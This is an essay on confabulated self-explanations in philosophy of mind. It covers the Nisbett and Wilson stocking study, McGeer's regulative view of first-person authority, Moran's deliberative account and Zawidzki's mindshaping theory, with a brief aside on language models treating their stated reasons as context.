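# Mindshaping and self-regulation through confabulated self-ascriptions

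## Confabulation, mindreading and mindshaping

People sometimes explain a choice by citing a reason that had nothing to do with it. When the speaker is sincere, psychologists and philosophers call this confabulation, and most treat it as a mistake about the past. The philosophers of mind Victoria McGeer, Tadeusz Zawidzki and Keith Frankish hold, in different ways, that someone who says what they believe or want also partly commits themselves to it, and can then live up to what they said. A reason invented after the fact may therefore come to guide what the person does later. This idea is associated with a theory of social life known as mindshaping, but the discussion of confabulation starts from older experiments, especially a small study of people choosing stockings.

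### The stocking study

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a pretend consumer survey in which 52 passersby judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Each participant said which pair was the best quality, and the interviewer then asked why. Participants preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked outright whether position could have made a difference, virtually everyone said no, usually with "a worried glance at the interviewer".

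Nisbett and Wilson found the position effect by accident while trying, without success, to influence people's choices with the smell of the garments. A companion survey of 378 people, using four different nightgowns, showed the same preference for items further to the right. They could only guess at the cause, suggesting that shoppers may habitually hold off on the first items in case something better comes along. The effect is not general. *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions*, a later article on influencing choices, notes that some studies find a preference for items at the edge of an array and others find an aversion to them. The argument from the stockings depends only on position having mattered on that occasion.

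Accounts differ over what the shoppers said. Strijbos and de Bruin (2015), in *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping*, report that they praised knit, sheerness or elasticity, while Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, mentions softness and colour. Nisbett and Wilson mention "knit, sheerness, and weave" some pages after describing the study, as an example of what people would find a plausible reason for liking stockings. The pairs did not differ in any of these respects.

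Plausibility is also central to Nisbett and Wilson's explanation. In their view, people asked why they made a choice infer what would normally lead someone to make it, using rules and theories from their culture, rather than remembering how they decided. They give the example of a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may have relied only on a general idea of why people enjoy parties and a quick check that his worst enemies had stayed away. Such answers can be right, but they go wrong when the real cause is something people don't expect to affect what shoppers choose, such as an item's position on a table.

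Nisbett and Wilson caution that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies cannot show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. They add that position may have been only one of several causes of a choice, and that some participants may have denied its influence to avoid looking foolish. This last possibility bears more on the denials than on the reasons, which participants gave before anyone mentioned position.

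*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a more basic objection, arguing that sceptics have picked the wrong target. It argues that people can introspect the process of deciding, and that the causes that start this process are a separate matter. This may well rescue introspection, but it does less to support the shoppers' explanations, because "I chose it for the knit" answers a question about why they chose it.

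### What counts as confabulation

The usual definition of confabulation comes from Max Coltheart and Martha Turner (2009), and Strijbos and de Bruin quote it in full. A person confabulates when they don't know the answer to a question, or have no access to it, but give one instead of saying "I don't know", with no intention to deceive. Typically the question is why they did or believe something. The answer is then a self-ascription, a statement or thought in which someone attributes a belief, desire, reason or trait to themselves.

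The condition about deceit separates confabulators, who believe their story, from liars, who know that theirs is untrue or unfounded. Separating confabulation from an honest mistake about the world takes more care, and Bortolotti does it with three imaginary shoppers. All three pick the right-most pair and say they did so because it was the brightest.

- Sylvia really did think it was the brightest, and chose it for that reason. She is wrong about the stockings and right about herself, so she has not confabulated.
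- Roberto chose under the influence of position. Brightness had no part in it, and his explanation is a confabulation. Having given it, he also comes to believe that the pair is the brightest, which is a second error.
- Swati, whom position influenced too, hears the question as a request to justify the choice. She offers a good reason for choosing stockings and makes no claim about what moved her, though the reason does not fit four identical pairs.

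Bortolotti allows that some of the real participants may have been Sylvias or Swatis. The right-hand pair's position could have made it stand out in a way that some people experienced as brightness. She thinks Roberto is the most plausible model for the group, and most writers on the topic agree, but the original data do not show which model fits each participant.

Under this definition, a confabulated answer can be true, though most known cases are false. A person with no access to the relevant facts can still give a true answer by luck, which is why Bortolotti prefers definitions based on a lack of grounds. The definition also covers clinical confabulation, a symptom of disorders that damage memory. For example, a man with frontal brain damage says he has been married for four months when he has been married for thirty years. Everyday confabulation occurs without such damage and requires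 only a cause that the person cannot detect.

*Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge* (2018) notes that when people explain their attitudes in everyday life, they tend to cite a motivating reason, meaning a consideration in light of which they take themselves to have formed the attitude. They seldom cite a bias or their upbringing. In experiments from 1989, Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked participants to think about the reasons for their attitudes and told them that nobody would ever read what they wrote. The participants still confabulated, so embarrassment at having to say "I don't know" cannot be the whole explanation.

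### First-person authority

If Sarah says she took the exit because she wanted to avoid a traffic jam, people will normally believe her. If a passenger says the same thing about Sarah, people are likely to ask how he knows. Philosophers call this difference first-person authority. We accept a person's claims about their own mind unless we have a special reason to doubt them. An abstract for AAP (2026), a conference of Australasian philosophers, describes first-person authority roughly as the deference we owe to one another's self-ascriptions in ordinary contexts.

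Authority in this sense is a standing among other people, and it is distinct from self-knowledge. *Knowing and Expressing Ourselves* (Winokur, 2021) separates the question of why others should defer to Sarah from the question of what special way, if any, she has of knowing her own mind. It is natural to suppose that people defer to Sarah because she is in the best position to know.

That supposition is why confabulation looks so damaging. *Does Confabulation Pose a Threat to First-Person Authority?* (de Bruin and Strijbos 2019) discusses Robin Scaife's version of the worry. Scaife argues that people sometimes give inaccurate accounts of their own decisions and cannot reliably tell, from the inside, which accounts are inaccurate. Anyone relying only on the first-person perspective can therefore never be certain that their self-knowledge is accurate. As evidence that people cannot reliably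 tell, Scaife cites experiments on choice blindness, in which people defend a choice they never made and show no sign of lower confidence.

This conclusion concerns certainty, which few people ever thought authority required. It also applies more narrowly than it seems to. The shoppers knew which pair they had chosen and that they preferred it. As Bortolotti argues, they did not know how the preference came about. The studies therefore mainly cast doubt on people's authority to say why they prefer or choose something. That is still a great deal to lose, since much of what people say about themselves consists of giving reasons.

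### Mindreading turned on oneself

The worry is that someone who gives a wrong account of the past loses their authority. Strijbos and de Bruin trace this worry to the assumption that self-ascriptions serve as a kind of mindreading, which means attributing mental states in order to represent correctly what is already in a mind, usually to explain or predict behaviour.

Two theories of mindreading long dominated the field. According to the Theory Theory, people attribute mental states using a tacit psychological theory that links those states to circumstances, behaviour and one another. According to Simulation Theory, they imagine themselves in the other person's position and see what they would think or want there. On both theories, mindreading aims at accuracy, and an attribution succeeds if it matches the mental states that caused the behaviour.

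The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that we have no direct access to our own beliefs, desires and decisions, and that we interpret ourselves by "turning our mindreading capacities upon ourselves". We have more evidence about ourselves than anyone else has, such as our mental images and feelings, but we draw conclusions from it with the same faculty we use to interpret other people. On his view, this process produces ordinary self-knowledge when it goes well, and confabulation when the evidence is misleading or the inference is faulty.

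Nisbett and Wilson report an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows that gives this view some of its best support. Women read a long file on a candidate for a counselling job. The experimenters varied five details of it, including whether the candidate was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The participants rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, then said how far each detail had influenced each rating. A second group never saw the file and only estimated how such details would influence a person. The two groups' answers were very similar, with correlations from .77 to .99. Both groups were also accurate about intelligence, where the culture has clear ideas about what counts. The participants' reports correlated .94 with the real effects and the outsiders' estimates .98. For the other three ratings, the participants' reports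 bore almost no relation to the real effects (correlations of −.31, .14 and .11), and the outsiders did no better. Making the judgements seems to have given the participants no advantage in explaining them.

*Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge* raises a problem for the view that people explain themselves and others by the same kind of inference. If they did, their mistakes should look alike in both cases, and apparently they do not. People tend to cite motivating reasons when they explain their own actions, while observers of the same actions more often cite plain causes. People are also quicker to see bias in someone else's judgement than in their own. Having more evidence about themselves does not obviously explain this, because giving people a report of another person's thoughts barely changed how biased they judged that person to be. The article concedes that nobody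 has tested the asymmetry directly for confabulated attitudes, but suggests that people who explain themselves are doing something besides working out causes, perhaps trying to meet an expectation that a rational person has reasons to give.

### Mindshaping and a second standard

The mindshaping view starts from expectations of that sort. Mindshaping means making minds fit shared norms and expectations, for example by teaching, imitation or correction, and also by attributing mental states. A parent who says to a child "you're sorry you hit her, aren't you" is telling the child what to feel and how to act on it, and may not be describing anything the child already feels.

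Zawidzki (2026), in *What Is Mindshaping?*, argues for the view by asking how people read one another's minds quickly enough to cooperate. What a person does depends on a whole network of beliefs and desires, so any finite stretch of behaviour is compatible with endlessly many sets of thoughts. The same object can frighten one person and leave another indifferent, depending on what each knows about it. Zawidzki answers that a community has already made its members alike. They have learned to notice the same facts and to prefer familiar outcomes, and throughout life they adjust their behaviour to fit roles that others can interpret. He grants that the proposal faces the serious challenge of explaining how people could shape each other to meet expectations without some reliable mindreading beforehand. De Bruin and Strijbos accept that mindreading happens, but hold that it works inside a practice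 whose main purpose is regulation.

On the mindshaping view, a self-ascription can be judged by two standards, while the mindreading view has only one. Suppose someone explains a past act by saying that they wanted a certain thing. The backward-looking claim is that they had this desire before they acted and that it helped to produce the act. On the mindreading view, only the truth of this claim matters. But the statement also leads other people to expect certain conduct from now on, and this forward-looking claim can turn out well or badly depending on what the speaker does.

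Strijbos and de Bruin illustrate the second standard with a parent who declares that time with the children matters more than promotion but keeps working late. The parent may have reflected honestly and reached the same conclusion every time, but at some point the other parent stops listening. The speaker gradually loses authority because their later conduct repeatedly fails to fit their words, even if nobody discovers what caused any past act. De Bruin and Strijbos therefore tie first-person authority to self-regulation, which they define as bringing one's words and deeds into line. A person can self-regulate upward, by changing their actions to fit the self-ascription, or downward, by changing the self-ascription to fit their actions.

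By this measure the stocking study is less informative than its fame suggests. It showed that the shoppers were unaware of a gap between what they said and what they did, but it did not test whether they could close it. De Bruin and Strijbos think it likely that shoppers who accepted the experimenters' explanation and repeated the survey would attribute their choice to position, which would be downward self-regulation. This is a reasonable guess. Upward self-regulation, in which someone who has claimed to care about the knit starts to choose by it, would be more surprising, and the 1977 study provides no evidence for or against it.

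*The Routledge Handbook of Mindshaping* (Zawidzki and Tison, 2025) has 37 chapters, including one on first-person authority and another on whether mindshaping a robot would create an artificial person. Language models raise a related question, because they too give reasons for their answers. A language model is a program that continues text. At each step, it computes how probable each possible next word or piece of a word is, given the text so far, called the context. It then selects one and adds it to the context. The probabilities are determined by the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that are fixed by training and normally stay the same while the model writes. A reason that a model has stated is therefore part of the context for what comes after it, whether or not it had anything to do with the answer it explains.

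Suppose a shopper says, falsely, that she chose the right-hand pair for its knit. From then on, perhaps because she said it, she does look at the knit before she buys, and friends who believed her find that she shops as they expected. Her later behavior can't change what influenced her at the survey table, so it is unclear what exactly becomes true when someone gives a false explanation and then lives up to it.

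## McGeer on self-ascriptions as commitments to others

A shopper who starts to look at the knit because she once said she cared about it is doing something ordinary. People say what they want or believe and then try to act accordingly, usually without having confabulated anything first. Victoria McGeer first gave an account of how this works in a 1996 paper, arguing that people who say what they believe or want take on a responsibility to others to think and act in keeping with it. Their first-person authority comes much more from how they handle that responsibility than from how well they can observe their own minds.

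In *Mind-making practices*, McGeer (2015) presents a regulative view of folk psychology, the everyday practice of making sense of people in terms of beliefs, desires and emotions. She thinks people use folk psychology mainly to form and regulate their minds according to norms their community shares, whereas what she calls the standard view treats it mainly as mindreading.

### The perfect observer

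On the standard view, a person's mental states are already there to be discovered, and the question is how the person comes to know them. Philosophers now tend to suppose that an unconscious mechanism tracks a person's beliefs and desires and produces further beliefs about them, much as people can sense the position of their limbs without looking. Few still believe in an inner eye. On this account, people have first-person authority because they have better access to their own mental states than anyone else does.

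If first-person authority rests on access, Nisbett and Wilson's experiments seriously undermine it. In *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority* (2008), McGeer accepts that people's access to the causes of their behaviour is too unreliable to justify believing them by default. A philosopher who grounds authority in superior access will therefore struggle to answer sceptics who call that authority an illusion. McGeer keeps first-person authority but looks for another basis for it.

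Her main argument uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Richard Moran, whose work she both builds on and criticises. It concerns a woman who perceives everything in her own mind, completely and without error. This ability alone gives her no power over what comes and goes there. She might watch a resentment grow and know its exact strength, yet be no more able to reason herself out of it than a stranger would be. As McGeer puts it, "Whatever drum she is marching to, it is not of her beating." A telepath could know just as much about the woman's mind, and it would be normal for the telepath only to observe it, but something is badly wrong if the woman can do no more than that with her own mind.

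A milder version of this happens in ordinary life. Someone says, "I guess I am a bit angry with her, given what I just did." The speaker has inferred the anger from behaviour, as any listener could, so the claim has no more authority than a listener's would. The speaker also sounds out of touch with the anger. McGeer wants one explanation for why people accept a speaker's claims about their own mind when those claims are not based on evidence, and why they suspect that something is wrong with a person who can know their own anger only through evidence.

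The thought experiment proves less than McGeer wants. It shows that perfect observation is not enough to make someone an agent, but a person could control her attitudes and still learn about them by observing them. *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency*, by Brie Gertler, defends a broadly similar empiricist view, that self-knowledge rests on empirical justification, against the charge that it turns people into mere observers of their minds. McGeer considers the related complaint that a theory of how people know their minds need not also explain agency. She replies that philosophers should explain the whole phenomenon, which includes our practice of holding people responsible for the attitudes they claim. This is a good reason to want more than a theory of observation, but it does not rule out observation as one way people know themselves.

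### Maker's knowledge

McGeer proposes instead that people have "maker's knowledge" of their attitudes. A cook knows the soup will have leeks in it because she decides what goes in, while her guests have to taste it to find out. Similarly, a person can say what she believes or wants because she forms and maintains the attitude herself.

This fits how people answer questions about themselves. A woman asked whether she feels like going to the cinema will normally think about the film and how tired she is rather than search her mind for a desire. She is making up her mind, perhaps again, and her answer expresses the result. Such an answer is an avowal, a self-ascription that expresses the speaker's endorsement of the attitude rather than merely reporting evidence about it. McGeer allows that people may also attend to how their bodies feel, especially when the question is about an emotion.

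McGeer adds that believers in inner observation already rely on direct expression. On their theory, a person with a belief about the weather forms a second belief, about the first one, and states the second. If stating the second belief required a third, stating the third would require a fourth, and the person would never get to speak. At some point the person must be able to put a state of mind into words without having observed it. McGeer asks why this could not happen with the original belief about the weather.

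A person with maker's knowledge of her beliefs and desires still has to judge what it is appropriate to think or want, given the facts and her situation, and can't just believe whatever she likes. Her judgement may not be enough to give her the belief or desire, because McGeer regards both as complex dispositions to think, speak, feel and act. Someone can endorse a claim and still lack many of the dispositions that go with fully believing it.

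*Problems for the Agency Model of Self-Knowledge* (2001) criticizes McGeer's 1996 paper, which said that I can govern my own actions to fit what I say about myself, but cannot make you behave as I say you hope or fear. Its main objection concerns someone who says at breakfast that he believes the Yankees won. It argues that, on McGeer's view, he acquires this belief by committing himself to a course of action and following it after breakfast, not by announcing it. His later actions make his earlier statement true, which leaves a gap in the explanation of what was going on at breakfast. The critique also questions whether a person's power over his own beliefs is so special, since he can make Reggie believe the Yankees won by telling him about the game and showing him the newspapers.

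The breakfast objection is strong for beliefs like this. Someone who has just read the score already has the relevant dispositions, and his later behaviour only displays them. McGeer's account suits attitudes that take effort to maintain, such as wanting to be a better friend. Someone who claims that at breakfast may be only partly right, and how right he is may depend on what he does during the rest of the day. The case of Reggie is less troubling, because if he reads the newspapers and then goes around saying that the Yankees lost, he is the one who has to explain himself.

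### How a self-ascription binds the speaker

Suppose a colleague asks Anna whether she wants to lead a new project. She thinks about what the project involves and what else she has to do, and concludes that leading it is worth wanting. In McGeer's terms, she has considered how she ought to be minded, given the current state of the world. When she says, "Yes, I want to lead it," she also commits herself to displaying that mind, for example by preparing for meetings and defending the project when others criticize it. Her colleague takes her at her word and stops looking for someone else.

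Anna then misses the first two planning meetings. Her colleague will probably ask her what is going on. If he only cared about predicting her, he could quietly lower his estimate of how much she wants the job. Anna might retract what she said, offer an excuse such as a sick child, apologise, or start coming to the meetings. McGeer counts all of these as ways to bring words and deeds back into "comprehensible alignment". Coming to the meetings would be upward self-regulation, and retracting would be downward.

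People have good reason to hold each other to what they say about themselves. They constantly need to know what others will do, and self-descriptions are a great help, but only if speakers generally keep to them. Speakers learn to do this because others hold them to it. McGeer finds further support in how angry people get at hypocrites. If we only wanted to predict a hypocrite, we could work out what he really believes and would have no need to get angry. This anger is weaker evidence than it seems, because a hypocrite has often misled people, which anyone would resent. But people also demand explanations from friends who meant what they said and fell short, and prediction alone does not account for that.

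Much self-regulation takes little effort or attention. McGeer says people often use their self-ascriptions as resolutions or reminders, which strengthen inclinations that fit them and weaken those that do not. A reminder could in principle have this effect even if the speaker had confabulated the reason it contains.

In *Lecture 4. Minds that speak form commitments and community*, Philip Pettit explains what commitment adds by looking at the excuses a speaker can make. He first considers someone who only reports on her beliefs. If she turns out to be wrong, she can save her reputation for reliability by saying that the evidence was misleading, or that things have changed since she looked at it. Because these excuses are so easy to make, her words give others little reason to rely on her.

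Pettit points out that people can also convey a belief by making a judgement about its subject matter. An engineer who says "the bridge is safe" lets people know what she believes, but she is talking about the bridge. If she later refuses to drive across it, she can hardly say that she had misread the signs of her belief, since she never consulted any. She can still say that she was wrong about the bridge or changed her mind after a new inspection. To give up the excuse of having changed her mind as well, she would need to make something more like a pledge, which Pettit discusses alongside avowal.

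The same distinction helps show which excuses Anna can make without undermining her authority. She can say that her child was sick, which is a fact about her circumstances, or that she changed her mind, which is hers to announce. If she says instead that she must have been mistaken about what she wanted, her colleague may well believe her, but she is then describing her desires as an observer would. If she did this often, he would be sensible to stop asking her what she wants and watch what she does.

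Speakers can also take on such accountability deliberately. Leo Townsend argues that people who expect "epistemic temptations" to abandon a belief can avow it to make themselves stick to it. For instance, someone who has concluded that he drinks too much might tell his sister, knowing that by Friday he will find reasons to think otherwise. He will then have to give those reasons to her too.

### The chess model

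McGeer compares folk psychology to chess. A beginner can learn the rules from a book, but becoming a reasonable player takes practice and a lot of correction from other people. It involves skills that players have to different degrees, such as visualising positions and recognising patterns. As the beginner improves, she also starts to see what her opponents are trying to do, often without working it out. They can see what she is trying to do as well, because they have all shaped their play by the same rules and strategies.

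This mutual understanding breaks down if someone moves a rook diagonally. A scientist studying an unfamiliar game would revise her theory of the rules, but a chess player thinks that one of the two players has made a mistake, and they work out which.

McGeer draws three lessons from this model. The first, which she calls the regulative lesson, is that a learner mainly has to acquire the ability to shape her own thought and action as the practice requires, and that she becomes able to predict other players as a result. The corrigibility lesson is that competence requires only a minimum ability to manage alone, but also a disposition to learn from other people's corrections and to correct them where appropriate. The social infrastructure lesson is that even good players still need other people to keep them up to standard, and those people need them in return.

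Norms play the role in folk psychology that rules play in chess. They cover what to believe on the available evidence, what to desire, and what to do given one's beliefs and desires. Some norms are local. McGeer mentions that in Japan prolonged eye contact is rude or aggressive, especially towards someone of higher status, while a Westerner may find quick glances shifty. The norms of folk psychology are far more complicated than the rules of chess, and people are always renegotiating them, so nobody finishes learning them.

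A critic might object that people have to learn chess but are rational by nature, and that we can explain why a squirrel runs from a dog although no squirrel has learned any norms. McGeer replies that an animal has to behave more or less rationally to survive, so people can often predict its behavior by working out what it ought to do. But the squirrel complies with norms blindly, whereas people can state them, argue about them and use them to correct themselves. People can also have values, which on her account are desires that they think they ought to have and try to live by.

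McGeer takes some of her evidence from autism. Researchers often attribute autistic people's difficulty in understanding others to a deficit in mindreading. She points out that non-autistic people have just as much trouble understanding autistic people, although their own mindreading is supposed to be intact. The regulative view predicts trouble on both sides because the two groups regulate themselves by different norms. This mutual difficulty is a problem for theories on which autistic people differ only in their ability to represent mental states, but it is less of a problem for mindreading theories in general. As McGeer notes when discussing the limits of simulation, someone who understands others by simulating them will do badly with any mind that works very differently from their own.

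### Why one failure does not cost a person her authority

A chess player who makes an illegal move is still a chess player if she takes it back when someone points it out. If she makes the same move in every game and nobody can get her to see the problem, her opponents will eventually conclude that she can't play.

McGeer treats failures of self-ascription in the same way. Someone who says she wants to lead a project and then neglects it has, in this instance, failed to be "self-knowing". The cause may be ignorance, laziness or another ordinary weakness. She loses her first-person authority only if she can no longer adjust her thought and action when other people point out the mismatch. The remedy is to make that adjustment, and studying her own mind more accurately would not be a substitute.

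Other people's reactions help sustain this capacity. McGeer draws here on the philosopher P. F. Strawson's work on attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. Resentment often prompts an excuse or an apology. A sincere apology can lead to forgiveness, which acknowledges that the offender understands the shared norm and has recommitted herself to it. Someone who responds to resentment in this way shows that others can still regulate her, and McGeer thinks this is what makes it fair to blame her.

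All this matches how people treat their friends. They don't stop believing what a friend says about his wishes because he once skipped the gym. But it is hard to say when a person loses this authority. McGeer describes the minimum competence as a "somewhat vaguely specified threshold", and her list of repairs makes it vaguer. If an apology counts as a response to correction, someone could apologise every week and never change. She does require a continuing disposition to live up to the norms, so apologies that lead to nothing should stop counting at some point, but she gives no test for when. It can also be hard for others to tell a person who cannot change from one who could but never does.

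### Moran and the parent who works late

Moran agrees with McGeer that people are not spectators of their own minds, but he traces first-person authority to deliberation alone. A person settles whether she believes something by considering whether it is true. If she is rational, her conclusion is her belief, and she does not have to do anything further to acquire it. A patient in therapy might be convinced by the evidence that she feels betrayed by a parent who died, yet not judge, when she thinks about the parent, that there was any betrayal. Because she can report the feeling but not avow it, Moran holds that she lacks ordinary self-knowledge, even if her report is accurate.

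He is therefore wary of indirect methods of changing one's attitudes, such as training, drugs or the help of friends. McGeer quotes his view that an attitude produced in this way "is inflicted on me, even if I am the one inflicting it." A person who relies on such methods is alienated from the attitude because she is treating her own mind as she might treat someone else's.

McGeer objects that this list puts careful training in the same category as taking drugs. She also thinks that Moran overlooks how much a person may still have to do after making up her mind. A trainee pilot knows that her bodily sense of orientation can be badly wrong in certain conditions and that she should trust the instruments, but she also knows that under stress she may trust her body instead. So she arranges for a warning buzzer, or for a co-pilot to tell her to look at the instruments. It would be odd to call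 her alienated from her belief in the instruments when she has gone to such trouble to make sure she acts on it.

The parent who keeps declaring that family matters more than promotion, and keeps working late, is harder to judge. De Bruin (2016), in *First-person Folk Psychology*, discusses a smoker in much the same position, who has decided to quit but still smokes, and who reaches the same conclusion every time he thinks it over. His partner suggests that he work on his triggers, such as stress or the company of other smokers, and ask friends and family not to give him cigarettes. De Bruin says Moran would have to call this bad advice, at least insofar as the smoker is trying to manipulate his own behaviour.

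Moran's account suggests that the parent look at the reasons again, since they may never have properly made up their mind, or may have lost sight of why the children matter more. But the parent has already reflected honestly, several times, and got the same answer. On McGeer's account, asking a colleague to send them home at five would make sense as part of keeping their word. McGeer would also be stricter with the parent, because each avowal invites the other parent to rely on it, and each late evening calls for some repair. The parent could change their hours, or admit that promotion matters more to them than they had said. The admission might be painful to hear, but it would give the family something they could rely on. The parent can't go on indefinitely repeating the avowal as if the late evenings had nothing to do with it.

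McGeer is more convincing about this case, but Moran can still object. He can agree that it is sensible for the parent to ask a colleague for help while denying that this expresses the parent's own view of what matters. A parent who thought only about how to manage their habits might stop asking whether they were right to put the children first. McGeer concedes that people who habitually look at themselves from the outside can lose confidence in their power to decide anything, and Moran accepts that people need both perspectives. De Bruin thinks the right balance may vary from person to person. He also notices that McGeer's account contains more mindreading than her opposition to the standard view might suggest, since the smoker has to observe himself well enough to find out what makes him smoke.

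McGeer uses George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch* to show that outside help can be admirable. The vicar Camden Farebrother secretly loves Mary Garth, but he has pleaded with her on behalf of Fred Vincy, a charming and feckless young man who loves her too. Mary accepts Fred on condition that he mend his ways. When Fred starts gambling again, Farebrother is tempted to say nothing and let him lose her. He does not trust himself to resist, so he confesses the temptation to Fred, explaining that he could "hardly secure" himself better in his original good intention than by telling him. Now that Fred knows, Farebrother would find it much harder to go back on that intention.

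Farebrother falls short of Moran's standard because his conclusion about what to do was not enough to settle what he wanted. McGeer thinks Farebrother's method deserves as much admiration as his aim. He warned Fred about a rival, refused to go on rescuing him without Fred's knowledge, and showed him how a person with conflicting desires can hold to a decision. But she is tempted to think that Farebrother might have achieved more in life if he had dwelt less on his weaknesses.

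McGeer's counterexample to Moran's ideal is the banker Nicholas Bulstrode, who has no trouble acting on his conclusions. He is certain that God has chosen him as an instrument, and he always concludes that what he wants serves God's cause. He gradually becomes a cheat and a fence for stolen goods, and finally he lets a servant mismanage the care of a sick enemy, who dies. Bulstrode believes his own reasons throughout, but his need to be important determines which reasons he finds convincing. McGeer concludes that attitudes that follow smoothly from a person's reasoning may be a sign of self-deception.

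Bulstrode is also a difficult case for McGeer. He too keeps his words and deeds consistent, by adjusting his reasons whenever his conduct requires it, and he would do rather well if consistency were the only measure. But he lacks the openness to correction that she later built into the chess model. In the 2008 paper, McGeer says that a mature person has to be able to see herself as she sees others, as someone whose desires may be steering her reasoning. She calls her ideal "rational agonism", from the Greek word for a contest. Under this ideal, people should still try to determine their attitudes by reason, but they should expect to struggle and should use whatever reasonable help they can find.

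This ideal does not guarantee good behaviour. McGeer discusses the American soldiers who tortured prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, some despite feeling anxious or revolted. Such people may treat a sound misgiving as a weakness and train themselves to work around it. She argues that they go wrong in deciding what to do, before any question of self-regulation arises, and admits she has no method for preventing such mistakes.

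## Zawidzki on why false self-descriptions persist

McGeer explains how people come to live up to what they say about themselves. Zawidzki agrees with much of her account, but he also asks why humans attribute beliefs and desires at all, and looks for the answer in the evolution of cooperation. This gives him an unusual explanation of confabulation. If people describe themselves partly to become easier to work with, a false self-description may serve that purpose well, and it would not be surprising if someone kept one for life.

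### The holism problem

In an example from Peters's *The Complementarity of Mindshaping and Mindreading*, a man who raises his hand outside a café may be greeting a friend, hailing a taxi or calling a waiter. An observer can't tell from the movement alone what he is thinking. Even someone who knows the man wants a taxi can't tell what he will do, because the man may think that taxis never stop there. The link between a thought and behavior depends on the person's other attitudes, which philosophers call holism.

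Zawidzki (2019), in *A new perspective on the relationship between metacognition and social cognition*, argues that holism makes mindreading a poor basis for fast cooperation. Nobody has managed to state adequate laws linking mental states to the situations that trigger them and the behaviour they produce. Simulation doesn't need such laws, but as McGeer also points out, it works badly between people who are not alike.

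Cognition and Culture's *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?* disputes that the problem is so severe, using a well-known test for children. In the test, a puppet called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and another puppet, Anne, moves it to a box. Children who understand false belief should say that Sally will look in the basket. Zawidzki points out in his 2013 book that Sally might know about the move and be pretending, and suggests that a child who had mastered the concept of belief would hesitate or look for more evidence. The article replies that people can be entitled to an opinion without ruling out every alternative, just as they may trust their eyes without being able to show that their eyes are reliable.

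This is a good reply to the demand for hesitation, but it doesn't solve the whole problem. People may trust their eyes because their eyes are reliable, and Zawidzki is asking what makes quick guesses about other minds reliable. He cites research in which facial expressions of emotion, and the behaviour that goes with other mental states, vary a great deal between people and cultures. He thinks that where the guesses are reliable, a shared culture has probably made them so. Peters's rival explanation is that stereotypes and automatic biases narrow down the possibilities before anyone starts to reason, and that many stereotypes are accurate because people notice how common a trait already is. Zawidzki could answer that teaching and imitation helped make the trait common, but Peters has still shown that mindshaping is not the only possible solution.

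Another of Zawidzki's arguments would apply even to perfect mindreaders. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt stag, but only if the other turns up. If they read each other's minds correctly, each learns that the other will come if he expects his partner to come, but not whether the other is coming. A community can solve this problem with a norm of treating certain words as commitments and penalising people who break them. Once a hunter has said "I'll be there at dawn", her partner has a reason to rely on her that he could not have found by reading her mind while she was undecided.

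### How people become alike

Zawidzki (2013) proposed in *Mindshaping* that human beings made interpretation easier by changing the people they had to interpret. Matteo Mameli had coined the word "mindshaping" in 2001, emphasizing attributions that become true partly because people make them. For example, adults may take a fussy baby to be distressed if they think it is a girl and angry if they think it is a boy, and the baby then learns to behave as they expect.

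Zawidzki uses "mindshaping" more broadly. His general definition, as Peters reports it, involves a target mind, a model, and a mechanism whose function is to make the target match the model. This covers baby rats learning to favour foods they have smelled on their mother's mouth. Dorsch (2025), in *Mindshaping and AI*, considers what might follow from shaping a social robot.

People have several such mechanisms. Children imitate trusted adults closely, and Andrews (2015) notes in *The Folk Psychological Spiral* that they copy even steps that seem to add nothing to the result. Adults teach children deliberately and enforce norms on one another. People also tend to find conformity rewarding in itself. In one brain study that Zawidzki cites, when participants disagreed with a group about a face's attractiveness, their brains produced something like an error signal, and their judgements then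 moved towards the group's.

Stories are another mechanism. Huebner (2013), in a review of the book *Mindshaping*, stresses that human beings can use models that do not exist yet. A young rat needs a real mother with food on her mouth, but a child can try to be like a hero in a story, and a group can try to live up to a legend about its founders.

In narrative self-constitution, people do this with stories about themselves. The character in the story becomes the model and the person telling it is the target. The story may begin as little more than an excuse. Andrews imagines arriving late to a meeting and blaming the traffic. Her colleagues may accept this, but she has acknowledged that the roads are usually busy at that hour, so they will expect her to allow for it in future. If she says instead that she stopped for coffee because she thought they could manage without her for the first few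 items, they can tell her that they needed her, and that excuse won't work again either. Each explanation changes what she has to do next time, even if she had really overslept.

Longer stories can also trap people. Zawidzki mentions children who have learned to think that success at school depends on inborn talent. They cope less well with failure and are less likely to learn difficult material, which seems to confirm that they lacked the talent. He also cites the philosopher Ian Hacking on nineteenth-century psychiatric patients diagnosed with "fugue", a spurious condition with widely publicised symptoms. The patients tended to shape their behaviour to fit the description.

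Huebner thinks the central hypothesis is probably true, but sees more continuity with other animals than Zawidzki does, since ordinary rewards and punishments shape a great deal of human behaviour too. He also objects to Zawidzki's use of group selection, the idea that a trait can spread because it helps whole groups do better than their rivals, to explain why cooperation is stable. These are serious objections to the evolutionary history, but they matter less for confabulation, because people could regulate their conduct today by the stories they tell about themselves, however humans acquired that ability.

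### Believing as a social role

Zawidzki explains belief attribution by comparing belief to social roles such as parent or teacher. Someone who takes on the role of parent knows roughly what others will expect of her and what she can expect of other parents. Similarly, he suggests that to believe something is to take on the role of a person who believes it.

He finds support for this in the work of the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who explains belief through the norms of giving and asking for reasons. Suppose Omar says that the last train leaves at eleven. On Brandom's view, he has committed himself to that claim. He is now obliged to provide evidence if someone challenges it, and entitled to make other claims consistent with it. A friend who says "Omar believes the last train leaves at eleven" is keeping track of what he has to defend and what else he may say. If he orders another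 drink at five to eleven and still expects to catch the train, she can ask him to explain himself.

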